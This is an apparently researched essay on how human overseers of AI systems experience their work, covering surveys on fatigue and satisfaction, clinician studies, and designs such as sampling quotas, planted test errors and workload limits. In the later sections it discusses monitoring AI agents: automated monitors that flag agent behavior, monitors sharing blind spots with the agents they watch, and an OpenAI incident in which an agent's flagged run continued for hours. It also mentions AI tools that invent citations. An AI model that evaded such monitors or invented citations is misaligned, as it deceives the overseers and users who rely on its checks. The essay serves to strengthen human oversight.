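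Which reading fits seems to depend on whether a person values programming for the activity or for the product, and on whether she knows enough to judge what the agent produces. These can vary separately, so a veteran may review code very well but hate doing it, and a newcomer may be delighted with a working program that she can't evaluate, at least until it breaks. Seniority should predict self-efficacy better than it predicts enjoyment, because long experience makes someone a better judge of the agent's code but also gives her more to miss about writing code herself.

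The groups in these studies differ in many other ways. Anthropic's engineers are well paid, chose to work for an AI company and had early access to its best tools. Dhanorkar and colleagues recruited only people who used agents at least weekly, which excludes anyone who tried them and gave up. The students had grades to worry about and were supposed to be learning a skill, so relying on AI defeated the purpose of their work, which isn't true for an employee. Any of these differences could explain why the professionals were content and the students were unhappy.

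Hiring will also make survey data on Anthropic's workforce harder to interpret over time. The company tripled in size in a year, according to Dominguez, so at least two-thirds of its staff were new. Hiring managers increasingly looked for judgment and "autonomy," meaning the ability to work without direction. A later survey could show more people enjoying managing agents because the company had hired people who like it, even if none of the longer-serving staff had changed their minds.

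Junior programmers' share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that in April 2026, about a third of the company's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. A staff survey would therefore include a shrinking share of junior programmers, the people most likely to feel as the students did.

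The drop in junior hiring matters for oversight as well as for surveys. Supervising agents may well be a promotion for the people doing it today, but most of them qualified for it by writing code. One senior engineer in the 2025 study could spot Claude's mistakes thanks to years of programming "the hard way," and thought that someone starting out now would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning. Hochstein argues that if companies across the industry stop hiring junior engineers, they will eventually run out of senior ones.

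## Surveys of workers who manage and check AI

Anthropic's programmers are an unusual group, and interviews with a few dozen people can't show how common their experiences are. Surveys can reach thousands of workers in many occupations. In the largest recent ones, people who work with AI appear more tired, more satisfied, more eager to quit or freer than before, depending on who ran the survey and which questions they asked. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell AI products or advice about AI.

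### Brain fry

In January 2026, Julie Bedard and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. They published the results in March as *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits from findings that companies need help adopting it well.

Workers who said their AI tools needed a lot of direct monitoring reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload than those whose tools needed little, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Bedard and colleagues call this monitoring "oversight" and consider it the most tiring way of working with AI. But their term also covers a marketer who rereads every AI draft before sending it out, even if nobody has assigned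 her to reduce the risk of harm.

The best-known result is that 14 percent of AI users had experienced "brain fry." According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), they answered yes when asked if they had ever had mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity." Someone who had felt this only once could answer yes. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue.

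Rates of AI "brain fry" were highest among marketing staff, at about 26 percent, and lowest among legal and compliance staff, at 5 percent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI 'Brain Fry,' Report Finds*. The low rate for compliance staff is a little surprising because their work already involves a lot of checking, but they may use AI less.

Among workers with brain fry, 34 percent intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25 percent of the others. At most about 208 people in the survey had experienced brain fry. At that number, about 71 of them intended to leave, 19 more than expected at the others' rate. Allowing for chance, the true gap could be from about 2 to 16 percentage points.

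People with brain fry also scored 11 percent higher on self-reported minor errors and 39 percent higher on major ones. These scores are the survey's closest measure of safety, but they leave out any mistakes people didn't notice.

### Tired but not burned out

Burnout is chronic stress at work that combines exhaustion, negative feelings about the job and reduced effectiveness. People who used AI to replace routine tasks had burnout scores 15 percent lower than people who didn't, but they were no less mentally tired.

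Bedard and colleagues explain that burnout questionnaires focus on emotional and physical distress, whereas acute mental fatigue comes from overtaxing attention and working memory. Suppose an analyst hands the expense reports she resented doing to an AI system and spends the time checking its market forecasts, which takes concentration. She may go home more tired but less fed up. Someone who approves harmless requests all day might instead finish with plenty of mental energy but not want to come back.

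Brain fry and burnout also last for different lengths of time. In Isarta's *Brain Fry*, Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, one of the researchers, says of brain fry, "When they take a break, it goes away." Burnout builds up over time. Brain fry that came back every working day might eventually turn into burnout, but a single survey can't show whether it does.

In UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026), Kellerman warns that employers who look only for burnout won't notice brain fry, because the two did not occur in the same people. That seems right, but it makes it harder to explain why people with brain fry were more likely to intend to leave. One possible explanation is that brain fry mostly affects early adopters and high performers, as Bedard told Axios. Their enthusiasm might keep their burnout scores low, while their skills make it easier to find another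 job. If so, some of them would have wanted to leave even without brain fry.

The lower burnout scores may not be entirely due to AI either. People who can choose which tasks to hand over to AI probably have more autonomy in the rest of their work, which could itself protect them from burnout.

### More satisfaction and more strain

BCG surveyed 11,749 people in 14 countries and regions for *AI at Work* (June 2026). Among regular AI users, 67 percent said they enjoyed their work more since adopting AI, and 41 percent reported a higher cognitive load. The two percentages add up to 108, so at least 8 percent of regular users reported both.

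The real overlap is probably much larger, because people under more strain were more likely to enjoy their work. Among those who had used AI regularly for less than six months, the share who enjoyed their work more was 43 points higher for people with a higher cognitive load. Among those who had used it for over a year, the difference was 21 points. People may enjoy the demands of learning to use AI at first. But BCG compared different people, so its survey can't show that anyone's enjoyment faded.

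The overall figures give a lot of weight to senior people, who made up about a third of the sample.

| Regular AI users | More satisfied | Higher cognitive load |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline office staff | 57% | 37% |
| Managers | 65% | 37% |
| Leaders | 77% | 48% |

In a company with 80 percent frontline staff, 15 percent managers and 5 percent leaders, these figures would imply that 59 percent were more satisfied, rather than 67 percent. Leaders also decide how others use AI, and people who chose a tool may enjoy it more than people who have to use it.

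Many respondents were doing something like oversight. Fifty-two percent spent more time reviewing and correcting AI output, and 47 percent said their roles had shifted toward managing and directing AI. BCG goes further in its press release, saying that the second group spends more time managing AI than doing the work itself. BCG doesn't report whether either group was more or less satisfied than other respondents, which would be more informative about oversight than the overall satisfaction figure.

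Half of the regular users who had heard of AI agents said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI. Without a clear role, many of them may have lacked mastery, even if they were enjoying themselves.

BCG also found that 68 percent of people at companies redesigning their work or business around AI were more satisfied, compared with 48 percent at companies that had only introduced AI tools. The redesign may explain the difference, but BCG sells advice on that kind of redesign, and more successful companies may be better able to afford both a redesign and good working conditions.

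### Glean and Microsoft

For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. They did the survey for the research institute of Glean, which sells software that connects AI systems to a company's information. The workers spent an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which Glean calls "botsitting."

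Only part of that time resembles oversight. Workers spent 2.3 hours giving AI the background it needed, 2.2 hours supervising its output, 1.7 hours fixing its mistakes, and the rest on cleanup and switching tools. For each additional 10 percent of their AI time spent fixing mistakes, workers were 40 percent more likely to feel worn out by AI. For the same increase in time spent supervising, they were only 10 percent more likely to. This is hard to reconcile with Bedard and colleagues' finding that monitoring is the most tiring part, unless their respondents counted correcting the AI as monitoring it.

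Hinds and colleagues also report that frequent botsitters were 73 percent more likely to be looking for another job. They used odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes, so this probably means 73 percent higher odds. If 20 percent of other workers were job hunting, about 30 percent of frequent botsitters would be, rather than 35 percent.

Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* also defines a frequent botsitter oddly, as someone who spends at least 40 percent of their AI time botsitting. A person who uses AI for one hour a week and spends half of it correcting mistakes therefore counts, but a person who spends 7 of 20 hours on corrections does not. The link between frequent botsitting and job hunting may partly reflect frustration with bad tools rather than the amount of checking.

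Glean argues that botsitting tires people, which makes them check less carefully. In its survey, 69 percent of AI users admitted to at least one kind of careless behavior, and 41 percent of workers sometimes delivered AI-generated work they couldn't explain. But the 69 percent includes people who had only used an unapproved tool, which breaks policy but isn't a failure to check. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40 percent of their AI time botsitting, compared with 33 percent for those who got little from AI. Some botsitting is presumably careful checking that an employer would want more of.

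Fifty percent of workers whose AI lacked access to important information felt worn out by it, compared with 18 percent of those whose AI had good access. This is the survey result that helps Glean most, because its *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) describes the company's products as supplying such access. Several of the researchers work at universities, which may make the survey more careful, but Glean still has a clear interest in this conclusion.

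Microsoft, which sells the Copilot assistant and tools for building AI agents, claims in its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) that as agents do more of the work, "our own agency expands," meaning that people have more room to direct the work, make decisions and own the outcomes. Of 20,000 AI users surveyed in ten countries, 66 percent said AI let them spend more time on high-value work, and 58 percent said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier.

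These answers show that people feel more capable, which is closer to self-efficacy than to autonomy. A designer can produce things she couldn't before while having less say over which tools she uses and how fast she works. Microsoft asked about feeling in control, but combined the answers with others into a general score for AI's impact. Workers who own the outcomes without enough control would be "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

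### Whether AI takes the tasks people like

Companies often promise that AI will take over the dull parts of a job. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026). They asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in total across 22 occupations, and compared the ratings with a patent-based index of how far AI could perform or speed up each task.

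Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness and contact with other people. If companies automate whatever AI can do, people may lose some of the tasks they enjoy and have to check AI's work on them instead. In Glean's survey, 51 percent of workers said AI had automated work they would have preferred to keep, which suggests that this is already happening. Anthropic's staff had mostly been able to keep such tasks in 2025.

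However, exposure measures which tasks AI could do, not which ones employers have given it. Ranjit and colleagues also chose mostly computer-based tasks with high estimated exposure, so their comparison leaves out most of the work that AI can't do.

In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) used the same workers and tasks to study which tasks people wanted to hand over. They scored each task on how pointless it felt. When that score was one standard deviation higher, people's desire for AI to do the task was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale, and the amount of human involvement they thought it would need was 0.22 points lower.

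Ghia and colleagues conclude that tasks that seem pointless are good candidates for delegation. This makes sense for motivation but is riskier for safety, because the tasks that felt most pointless included processing loan applications. That work may be tedious, but a mistake can keep an applicant from buying a home, and the EU AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. An employer who assigned overseers according to how meaningful a task feels could leave such decisions with little checking. Ghia and colleagues note that a task can feel pointless and still serve an important purpose, such as accountability.

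### Radiologists and other clinicians

Peer-reviewed surveys of clinicians are not marketing for software vendors, but they also mostly cover people who use AI. In the largest, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists at Chinese hospitals in 2023, 89 percent of those invited. Burnout affected 42.9 percent of the radiologists who regularly used AI to read images and 37.3 percent of the others.

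The typical AI user also had a heavier workload, reading 131 images a day and working 45 hours a week, compared with 100 images and 40 hours for the others. When Liu and colleagues weighted the answers to make the two groups more alike in workload and other respects, the rates became 40.9 and 38.6 percent, and the gap shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3.

After weighting, about 78 percent of each group said they had autonomy, and about 65 percent of each found their work meaningful. This doesn't support Microsoft's claim that AI expands people's agency, although a tool that reads scans is not an AI agent. The autonomy question came from a general engagement questionnaire by the polling company Gallup, which has no direct question about control over methods or working hours.

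The link between AI use and burnout seems to depend heavily on radiologists' attitudes to AI. Among those reluctant to accept it, constant users had 2.5 times the odds of burnout of those who didn't use it regularly, compared with 1.3 times among those who accepted it. A radiologist who has to use a tool she distrusts may lack volition, even if she is free to overrule it.

Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, describe another Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, in which radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout. Perhaps AI is stressful at first and people get used to it. Or the radiologists who found it most stressful may have already stopped using it or left.

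Clinicians' experiences also depend on what the AI does. Gong, Bang and Lee reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026). AI systems that write notes during appointments reduced workload, and in three studies the odds of burnout roughly halved. For AI used in medical imaging or clinical decisions, the findings on workload were mixed or showed an increase, though the evidence was very weak. The note-taking results came from volunteers who adopted the tools early, and are uncertain enough that burnout could rise at another hospital.

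The difference makes sense, because a doctor who gets a draft note no longer has to write one, but a radiologist with an AI tool usually still has to read the scan and must also consider what the AI has marked. Parikh and Lexa report that some radiologists now explain in writing why they disagree with the AI's false alarms. They also cite evidence that people are more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it. The nurses interviewed for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* also complained of extra checking, because some systems made up citations and others often raised false alarms.

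### Could workload explain the fatigue?

Liu and colleagues' weighting suggests another explanation for Bedard and colleagues' main result. Having too much work may both tire people and lead them to use more AI, which gives them more of it to monitor.

In this invented example, fatigue depends only on total workload. Overloaded workers score 3.5 on a five-point fatigue scale and everyone else scores 2.0, however much AI they monitor. Sixty percent of people who do a lot of monitoring are overloaded, compared with 40 percent of those who do little.

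| Monitoring of AI | Overloaded workers | Other workers | Average fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 people, score 3.5 | 40 people, score 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Low | 40 people, score 3.5 | 60 people, score 2.0 | 2.6 |

The high-monitoring group is about 12 percent more tired, as in the survey, although monitoring has no effect on anyone. Comparing people with the same workload would show this, because the difference disappears within each column.

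Bedard and colleagues found that people were more tired if AI had increased their work. They argue that monitoring and extra work together make employees responsible for more results in the same amount of time. But asking whether AI increased someone's work doesn't capture overload from other causes, such as colleagues resigning. Other features of the workplace were also strongly linked to fatigue. Workers who felt that their employer valued work-life balance had fatigue scores 28 percent lower, a bigger difference than between high and low monitoring.

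Adjusting for workload could also hide a real effect. If monitoring AI adds six hours to a person's working week, those hours are part of the burden of oversight, but comparing people with equal workloads would exclude them. There is some evidence that AI itself adds work. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, describes an eight-month study of a 200-person American technology company, in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI tools increased employees' workloads and led to more burnout. Researchers would need to record people's workloads before and after they started monitoring AI to separate these explanations.

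### Why the surveys seem to disagree

The positive surveys mostly asked people how they felt about using AI. Someone who uses AI to finish a presentation in half the time has good reason to be satisfied, and checking the slides is a small part of her job. A clinical safety officer who audits an AI tool doesn't get that benefit. BCG's June survey would count both as regular AI users, and the first kind is probably far more common.

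Nearly all the answers are also self-reports from a single moment. A worker having a terrible week may say that she is exhausted, that her AI tools need constant attention and that she wants to quit, even if none of these caused the others. Microsoft acknowledges that, for this reason, its results show associations, not causes. Wu and colleagues' experiments avoided part of the problem by measuring motivation after each task. Respondents to BCG's June survey had to judge how their enjoyment had changed since they adopted AI, so some had to remember how they felt more than a year earlier.

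People who dislike the work are also more likely to be missing from surveys. Suppose 100 people start reviewing AI output, and 60 like the work and 40 dislike it. If half of those 40 leave within a year and nobody else does, a survey of the remaining 80 will show that 75 percent like the job, up from 60 percent. Surveys limited to AI users can also miss people who disliked using AI and stopped, but stayed in their jobs. Microsoft screened out people who never used AI at work, and BCG's satisfaction figures cover only people who use it at least several times a week.

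Low response rates can make this much worse. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency clinicians' average workload score fell from 72 to 32 after their hospitals introduced AI note-taking. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 the second, and the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 were actively using the tool, so the second score left out anyone who had tried it and given up.

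## Ways to redesign oversight roles and what they cost in safety

If an employer learns from a survey that its overseers are bored or worn out, it still has to decide what to change. Most of the obvious changes also affect which errors the overseers see, and some would improve the job but let more errors through.

### Asking overseers what they need

Before they followed the tutors, Faas and colleagues held four design workshops with people who had graded student work, and published the results in October 2025. Each group had three members, either computer science students or psychology researchers. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers to two exercises on paper, or about 15 seconds per answer.

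Most of them began by grading every answer again and comparing their grade with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and they couldn't finish. One psychologist knew she was supposed to be overseeing the AI, but the answers looked so much like exam papers that she graded them out of habit. Others felt useless, bored or tired. Looking back, they thought it would be better to check only some of the answers, such as those with full marks, no marks or an unusual approach. Some preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

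Two computer scientists in the same group checked an AI's grading in different ways. One reviewed answers that had received full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. The other was happier looking for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, reasoning that extra points do a student no harm. But an overseer who works this way will miss every error in a student's favor.

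The participants wanted to know exactly what their role was, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people or with the AI. In a second session, they built paper prototypes of a better interface. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with the SMART model to produce twelve considerations for designers.

| SMART characteristic | What to consider | Example from the workshops |
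|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills | A mix of exercises, answer lengths and student mistakes |
| Stimulating | A meaningful contribution | A separate area for students close to the pass mark |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
| Mastery | Understanding the role | A button to change a grade, but none to accept it |
| Mastery | Feedback | Grade statistics that update after the overseer intervenes |
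| Autonomous | Control over timing | A place to save a test for later |
| Autonomous | Control over method | Tools for sorting and grouping tests |
| Relational | Contact with other overseers | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers |
| Relational | Contact with the people affected | Encouraging comments to students |
| Relational | Relationship with the AI | A chatbot with a human name, or a penguin that dances at good answers |
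| Tolerable | Overload | Figures that help the overseer decide where to spend her time |
| Tolerable | Role conflict | Asking the AI to regrade a test instead of regrading it oneself |

Participants sometimes chose to have less control. They left out the "accept" button because it tempted them to judge every test, and one group preferred to postpone corrections to keep finding errors separate from fixing them. These choices suit a university that wants a sample of tests checked, but would be less suitable for a hospital that needs a record that someone looked at every scan.

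Faas and colleagues offer the considerations as points for reflection because improving one part of the job can harm another. Telling an overseer how many tests she hasn't checked gives her feedback but may overwhelm her. A humanlike AI might make her feel less alone but also more inclined to trust it. The workshops can't show which designs work, since the analysis covers what twelve people said and drew, not how many grading errors they caught. The tutors later tried several of these features for about three weeks, with mixed results.

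### Choosing what to review

Letting overseers choose their cases gives them method autonomy and more variety. The effect on safety depends on whether the cases they find interesting are also the ones the AI gets wrong.

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases a week, 20 of them faulty, and an overseer has time to read 100. If she reads 100 at random, she will see two faulty ones on average. Now suppose she finds 200 of the cases interesting and picks her 100 from those. If the AI fails mostly on unusual cases, the interesting ones might include 12 of the 20 faulty cases, and she will see six on average. If it fails mostly on dull cases, the interesting ones might include only two, and she will see one on average. Under a mixed quota, she picks 60 interesting cases and a computer draws 40 at random from the rest.

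| Cases she reads each week | Faulty cases seen if most faults are in interesting cases | Faulty cases seen if nearly all are in dull cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 by interest | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 by interest, 40 at random | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The mixed quota never performs best, but it lets the employer find out where the faults are. After 13 weeks, the overseer will have read 780 cases she chose and 520 picked at random. If the faults are mostly in interesting cases, about 6 percent of her chosen cases and 1.7 percent of the random ones will be faulty. If nearly all the faults are in dull cases, the figures will be about 1 percent and 2.1 percent, and the employer should increase the random share. If she had chosen every case herself when the faults were in dull cases, she would have found 13 faults in 1,300 cases and might have concluded that the AI was twice as reliable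 as it is.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends a similar check for companies using AI in their research. The companies would track defects in randomly selected outputs, such as code changes, and record whether someone found each one during review, before the output went into use or only afterward.

These calculations assume that the overseer catches every fault in the cases she reads, but she may well catch more of them when the cases interest her. If she catches 80 percent of the faults in cases she chose but only 50 percent in random ones, reading at random catches one fault a week. Choosing by interest catches 4.8 in the favorable situation and 0.8 in the unfavorable one, where she loses little. At these rates, choosing by interest is better whenever more than 1.25 percent of the chosen cases are faulty. But the two rates are invented, and whether choice improves attention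 this much is an open question.

One psychologist in the workshops suggested starting with the grades the AI was least sure of, "where they need me most." This could make the work feel useful and help reviewers find more errors. Reviewers would still need to check a random share of the grades to catch errors the AI makes confidently.

### Authority to override and feedback on results

Effective oversight requires at least some authority to override the AI. This authority should also help overseers feel that they are acting by choice, and people in the University of Auckland's online experiment were more motivated when they got it early. But overseers also use it to reverse good decisions, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters often did.

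An employer could let the overseer flag a problem and have someone else decide what to do. This should prevent some needless overrides, but it is slower and gives the overseer less control. Whether it is better than letting her act alone probably depends on how much harm a delay would do. Someone watching a robotaxi should be able to stop it at once and explain later, whereas a disputed grade can wait for a second opinion.

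Feedback on results should improve both motivation and skill. Faas and colleagues suggest showing overseers how many AI errors they found, or how many students passed because of their corrections. An overseer who sees the number of passes every day could start looking only for corrections that turn a fail into a pass. Accurate feedback can also make her less willing to report errors, because she keeps seeing how rare they are.

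The most useful feedback tells a reviewer about errors she missed, but finding those errors takes a lot of rechecking. If she reads 100 random cases a week containing two faults and catches one, a colleague who rechecks ten of the 100 will find the missed fault only about once in ten weeks.

### Planted test errors

An employer can provide this feedback much faster by planting errors and checking whether the overseer finds them. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners then see threats more often and get regular feedback on their performance, which they otherwise lack because real threats are so rare.

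According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that hadn't, and screeners said it made their work more engaging. Planted errors may therefore make oversight both more satisfying and more effective. But the airports that adopted the system could differ from the others in other ways, and authorities keep the performance data secret, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is.

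In the first of the same paper's four experiments, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10 percent of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. Adding 50 test displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. Grouping the test displays into one block, with a T in half of them, worked about as well as scattering them.

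In later experiments, students looked for either a T or an O, and the tests helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew students' attention toward shapes similar to that letter. Students got better at finding it even without feedback, but only those who got feedback also improved at finding the other letter. This is a serious limitation for AI oversight, because planting invented citations might teach reviewers to spot invented citations without helping them catch wrong drug doses. Employers also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

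Planted errors also take up the overseer's time. If 20 of her 100 weekly cases are tests and the other 80 are random real cases, she will see 1.6 real faults on average, instead of the two she would see in 100 real cases. To catch as many real faults as she would without the tests, she has to raise her detection rate by a quarter, for example from 60 to 75 percent. The employer must also remove any planted error she misses before it does damage.

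In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) recommend that the companies building the most advanced AI use planted errors. Their employer, Apollo Research, has already tested two companies' automated monitors by inserting faults into records of AI agents' work, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag. They point out that American clinical laboratories must already process samples whose results only the regulator knows. They also warn that such tests probably overstate how well people detect errors, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

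Errors planted in the material an overseer reviews give her a reliable measure of her own ability, which ordinary oversight rarely does. She may welcome these tests if a low score leads to practice. If it leads to dismissal, she may come to see them as traps and flag anything doubtful.

### Breaks, rotation and workload limits

Laboratory studies of vigilance strongly support breaks, though most didn't involve AI. In the workshops, one group added break reminders to its prototype, and two added reminders to finish after a certain time. Faas and colleagues didn't test either kind of reminder.

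When outputs can wait for review, a break does little more than delay the work, but it leaves a live feed unwatched unless someone takes over. Two people could swap every 30 minutes between the feed and other work, so that each watches for four hours of an eight-hour shift. Neither would watch past the point where detection usually declines, but each shift would need 15 handovers. With two minutes of overlap each time, handovers would take half an hour in total, and the person taking over could still misunderstand a situation that began before their turn.

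Rotating people between AI systems would add variety to their work, but they would know each system less well. One of the Chinese safety drivers needed about a year to get to know his car.

Limiting how many AI agents each person supervises addresses overload rather than boredom. Suppose each agent asks a question every 20 minutes, and a careful answer takes four minutes. Answering five agents would fill the supervisor's day. With ten, she would have only two minutes per question, so she would have to answer carelessly or leave agents waiting. With a limit of three, answering questions would take up 60 percent of her time, leaving the rest for her own work and unexpected problems.

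If an employer limits how much each overseer reads, it has to run fewer agents or hire more people. Otherwise, the overseers will be less tired but more of the agents' work will go unchecked. Researchers do not yet seem to have compared different limits in a trial.

A limit that works on an ordinary day can also fail in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 warnings at a company whose staff review about 50 records a week. At that pace, reading all the warnings would take almost two years, although staff could presumably speed up. In a real incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another 2.5 hours. Employers therefore need spare capacity to fix problems as well as notice them.

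### Mixing oversight with other work, and training

If an oversight task is too dull for a better interface to help, Faas and colleagues suggest combining it with other tasks. A radiologist who spends half her week reading scans herself gets more variety and keeps practicing the skills she needs to judge the AI. She also sees colleagues and patients, so the oversight task doesn't have to meet all her social needs.

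Oversight may get only the time left over from her other work, because her own scans have deadlines and patients waiting, while nobody may notice if she audits fewer of the AI's diagnoses. The employer could reserve hours for auditing and have her audit cases from other departments, which would also reduce the conflict of interest in overseeing a tool she uses. The tutors and oncology staff both combined oversight with other work, but neither study compared them with full-time overseers, so the benefits are plausible but unproven.

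Training should help with mastery. One workshop participant found it hard to concentrate on overseeing the AI, partly because the group knew so little about it. The evidence is better for specific kinds of training than for training in general. Detailed rules made workers more accurate in Laux and colleagues' study, and trainees in the quality control experiment coped better with AI failures after practicing decisions themselves.

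Training takes staff away from their work, and part of it goes out of date whenever the AI changes. A course that covers only known errors could leave overseers too confident about unfamiliar ones. Training also can't make up for a missing stop button or a manager who ignores reports.

### Automating routine checks

A more radical proposal is to automate routine checks and leave people with fewer, weightier decisions. In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) asks why an overseer has to be human if a machine would do the job better. He gives the example of bank staff who have to process huge numbers of money-laundering alerts. Automating the low-priority alerts would give them more time for the critical ones. He also cites research suggesting that human supervision can create a false sense of security.

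Automating checks would remove much of what overseers dislike, and AI companies already do this. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. Nobody could read all 100,000 carefully, so without automated checks there would often be no check at all.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an attempt to divide oversight of a system that runs AI agents between machines and people. In an earlier study of 22 incidents, people who looked at the output as a user would caught about 70 percent, while ordinary software tests caught almost none of the failures that looked plausible. A new automated observer now checks every day for each known pattern of plausible failure, which had previously gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. But it caught none of the four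 incidents held back from its development. The sample is small, but the result supports leaving known problems to the machine and having people look for new ones.

The main objection is that people learn to recognize new problems by doing routine checks. A reviewer who sees only the 50 most suspicious records each week may forget what normal work looks like, and a newcomer may never learn it. This is Bainbridge's irony again, except that now the checking is automated as well as the work. The remaining cases could also be exhausting, as they were for the customer service staff who lost their easy requests.

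Pistillo and colleagues warn that automated monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they are running. If they are right, a company can't safely limit people to approving finished work.

A company could give overseers some practice by having them check a random sample of routine cases without seeing the automated verdict. In the earlier example, the overseer might check 40 of the 1,000 cases each week this way. She would stay familiar with ordinary outputs, and the company would learn what its automated checker misses. Forty cases may not be enough to maintain a difficult skill, and some of the boredom would return, but far less than if she checked everything.

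People who make the weightier decisions need to be tested too. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run or deploying a new system inside the company. The companies would then mix deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents in with the real ones and report how many the decision makers reject. A senior manager who approves most of the flawed proposals provides little more oversight than a clerk who approves everything without reading it, even if her work is more interesting.

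### Protecting an overseer's independence

An overseer may notice an error and still let it through because she fears losing her job. The law can help with this, though a better interface won't. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers companies that organize work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. Their software assigns jobs, sets pay and can suspend workers' accounts.

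Article 10 requires these companies to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively. Overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override the software. While in this role, they have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment." Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such protection.

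Suppose an overseer at a delivery company reverses 30 suspensions in a month because the software mistook road closures for slow riding, and her manager wants fewer reversals. Under the directive, the company may not dismiss or discipline her for making them, and "other adverse treatment" could plausibly cover a worse shift pattern or a lost bonus. This protection removes a motive for approving decisions she thinks are wrong. But it might also make an overseer who overrides carelessly harder to replace, since she could claim the company was punishing her for doing her job.

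The directive's protection against dismissal has gaps. Under Article 23, if people who do platform work establish facts that suggest they were dismissed for exercising their rights under the directive, the company must prove that it had another reason. This rule doesn't cover the office staff who oversee the software. Article 11 gives workers access to a contact person who can explain automated decisions. This person also needs competence, training and authority, but the article doesn't protect them from dismissal.

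The directive also has few provisions on the quality of the overseer's job. The phrase "sufficient human resources" could support an argument for a manageable workload, but the directive sets no maximum number of cases per person. Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, but without enough time or information, that person could end up approving the software's suggestions all day. Companies have financial reasons to take such rules seriously. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

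For now, few overseers can rely on the directive. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and says that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the requirements. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Employees generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law puts it into effect, so an overseer in Berlin who reverses 30 suspensions would have to rely on ordinary German employment law.
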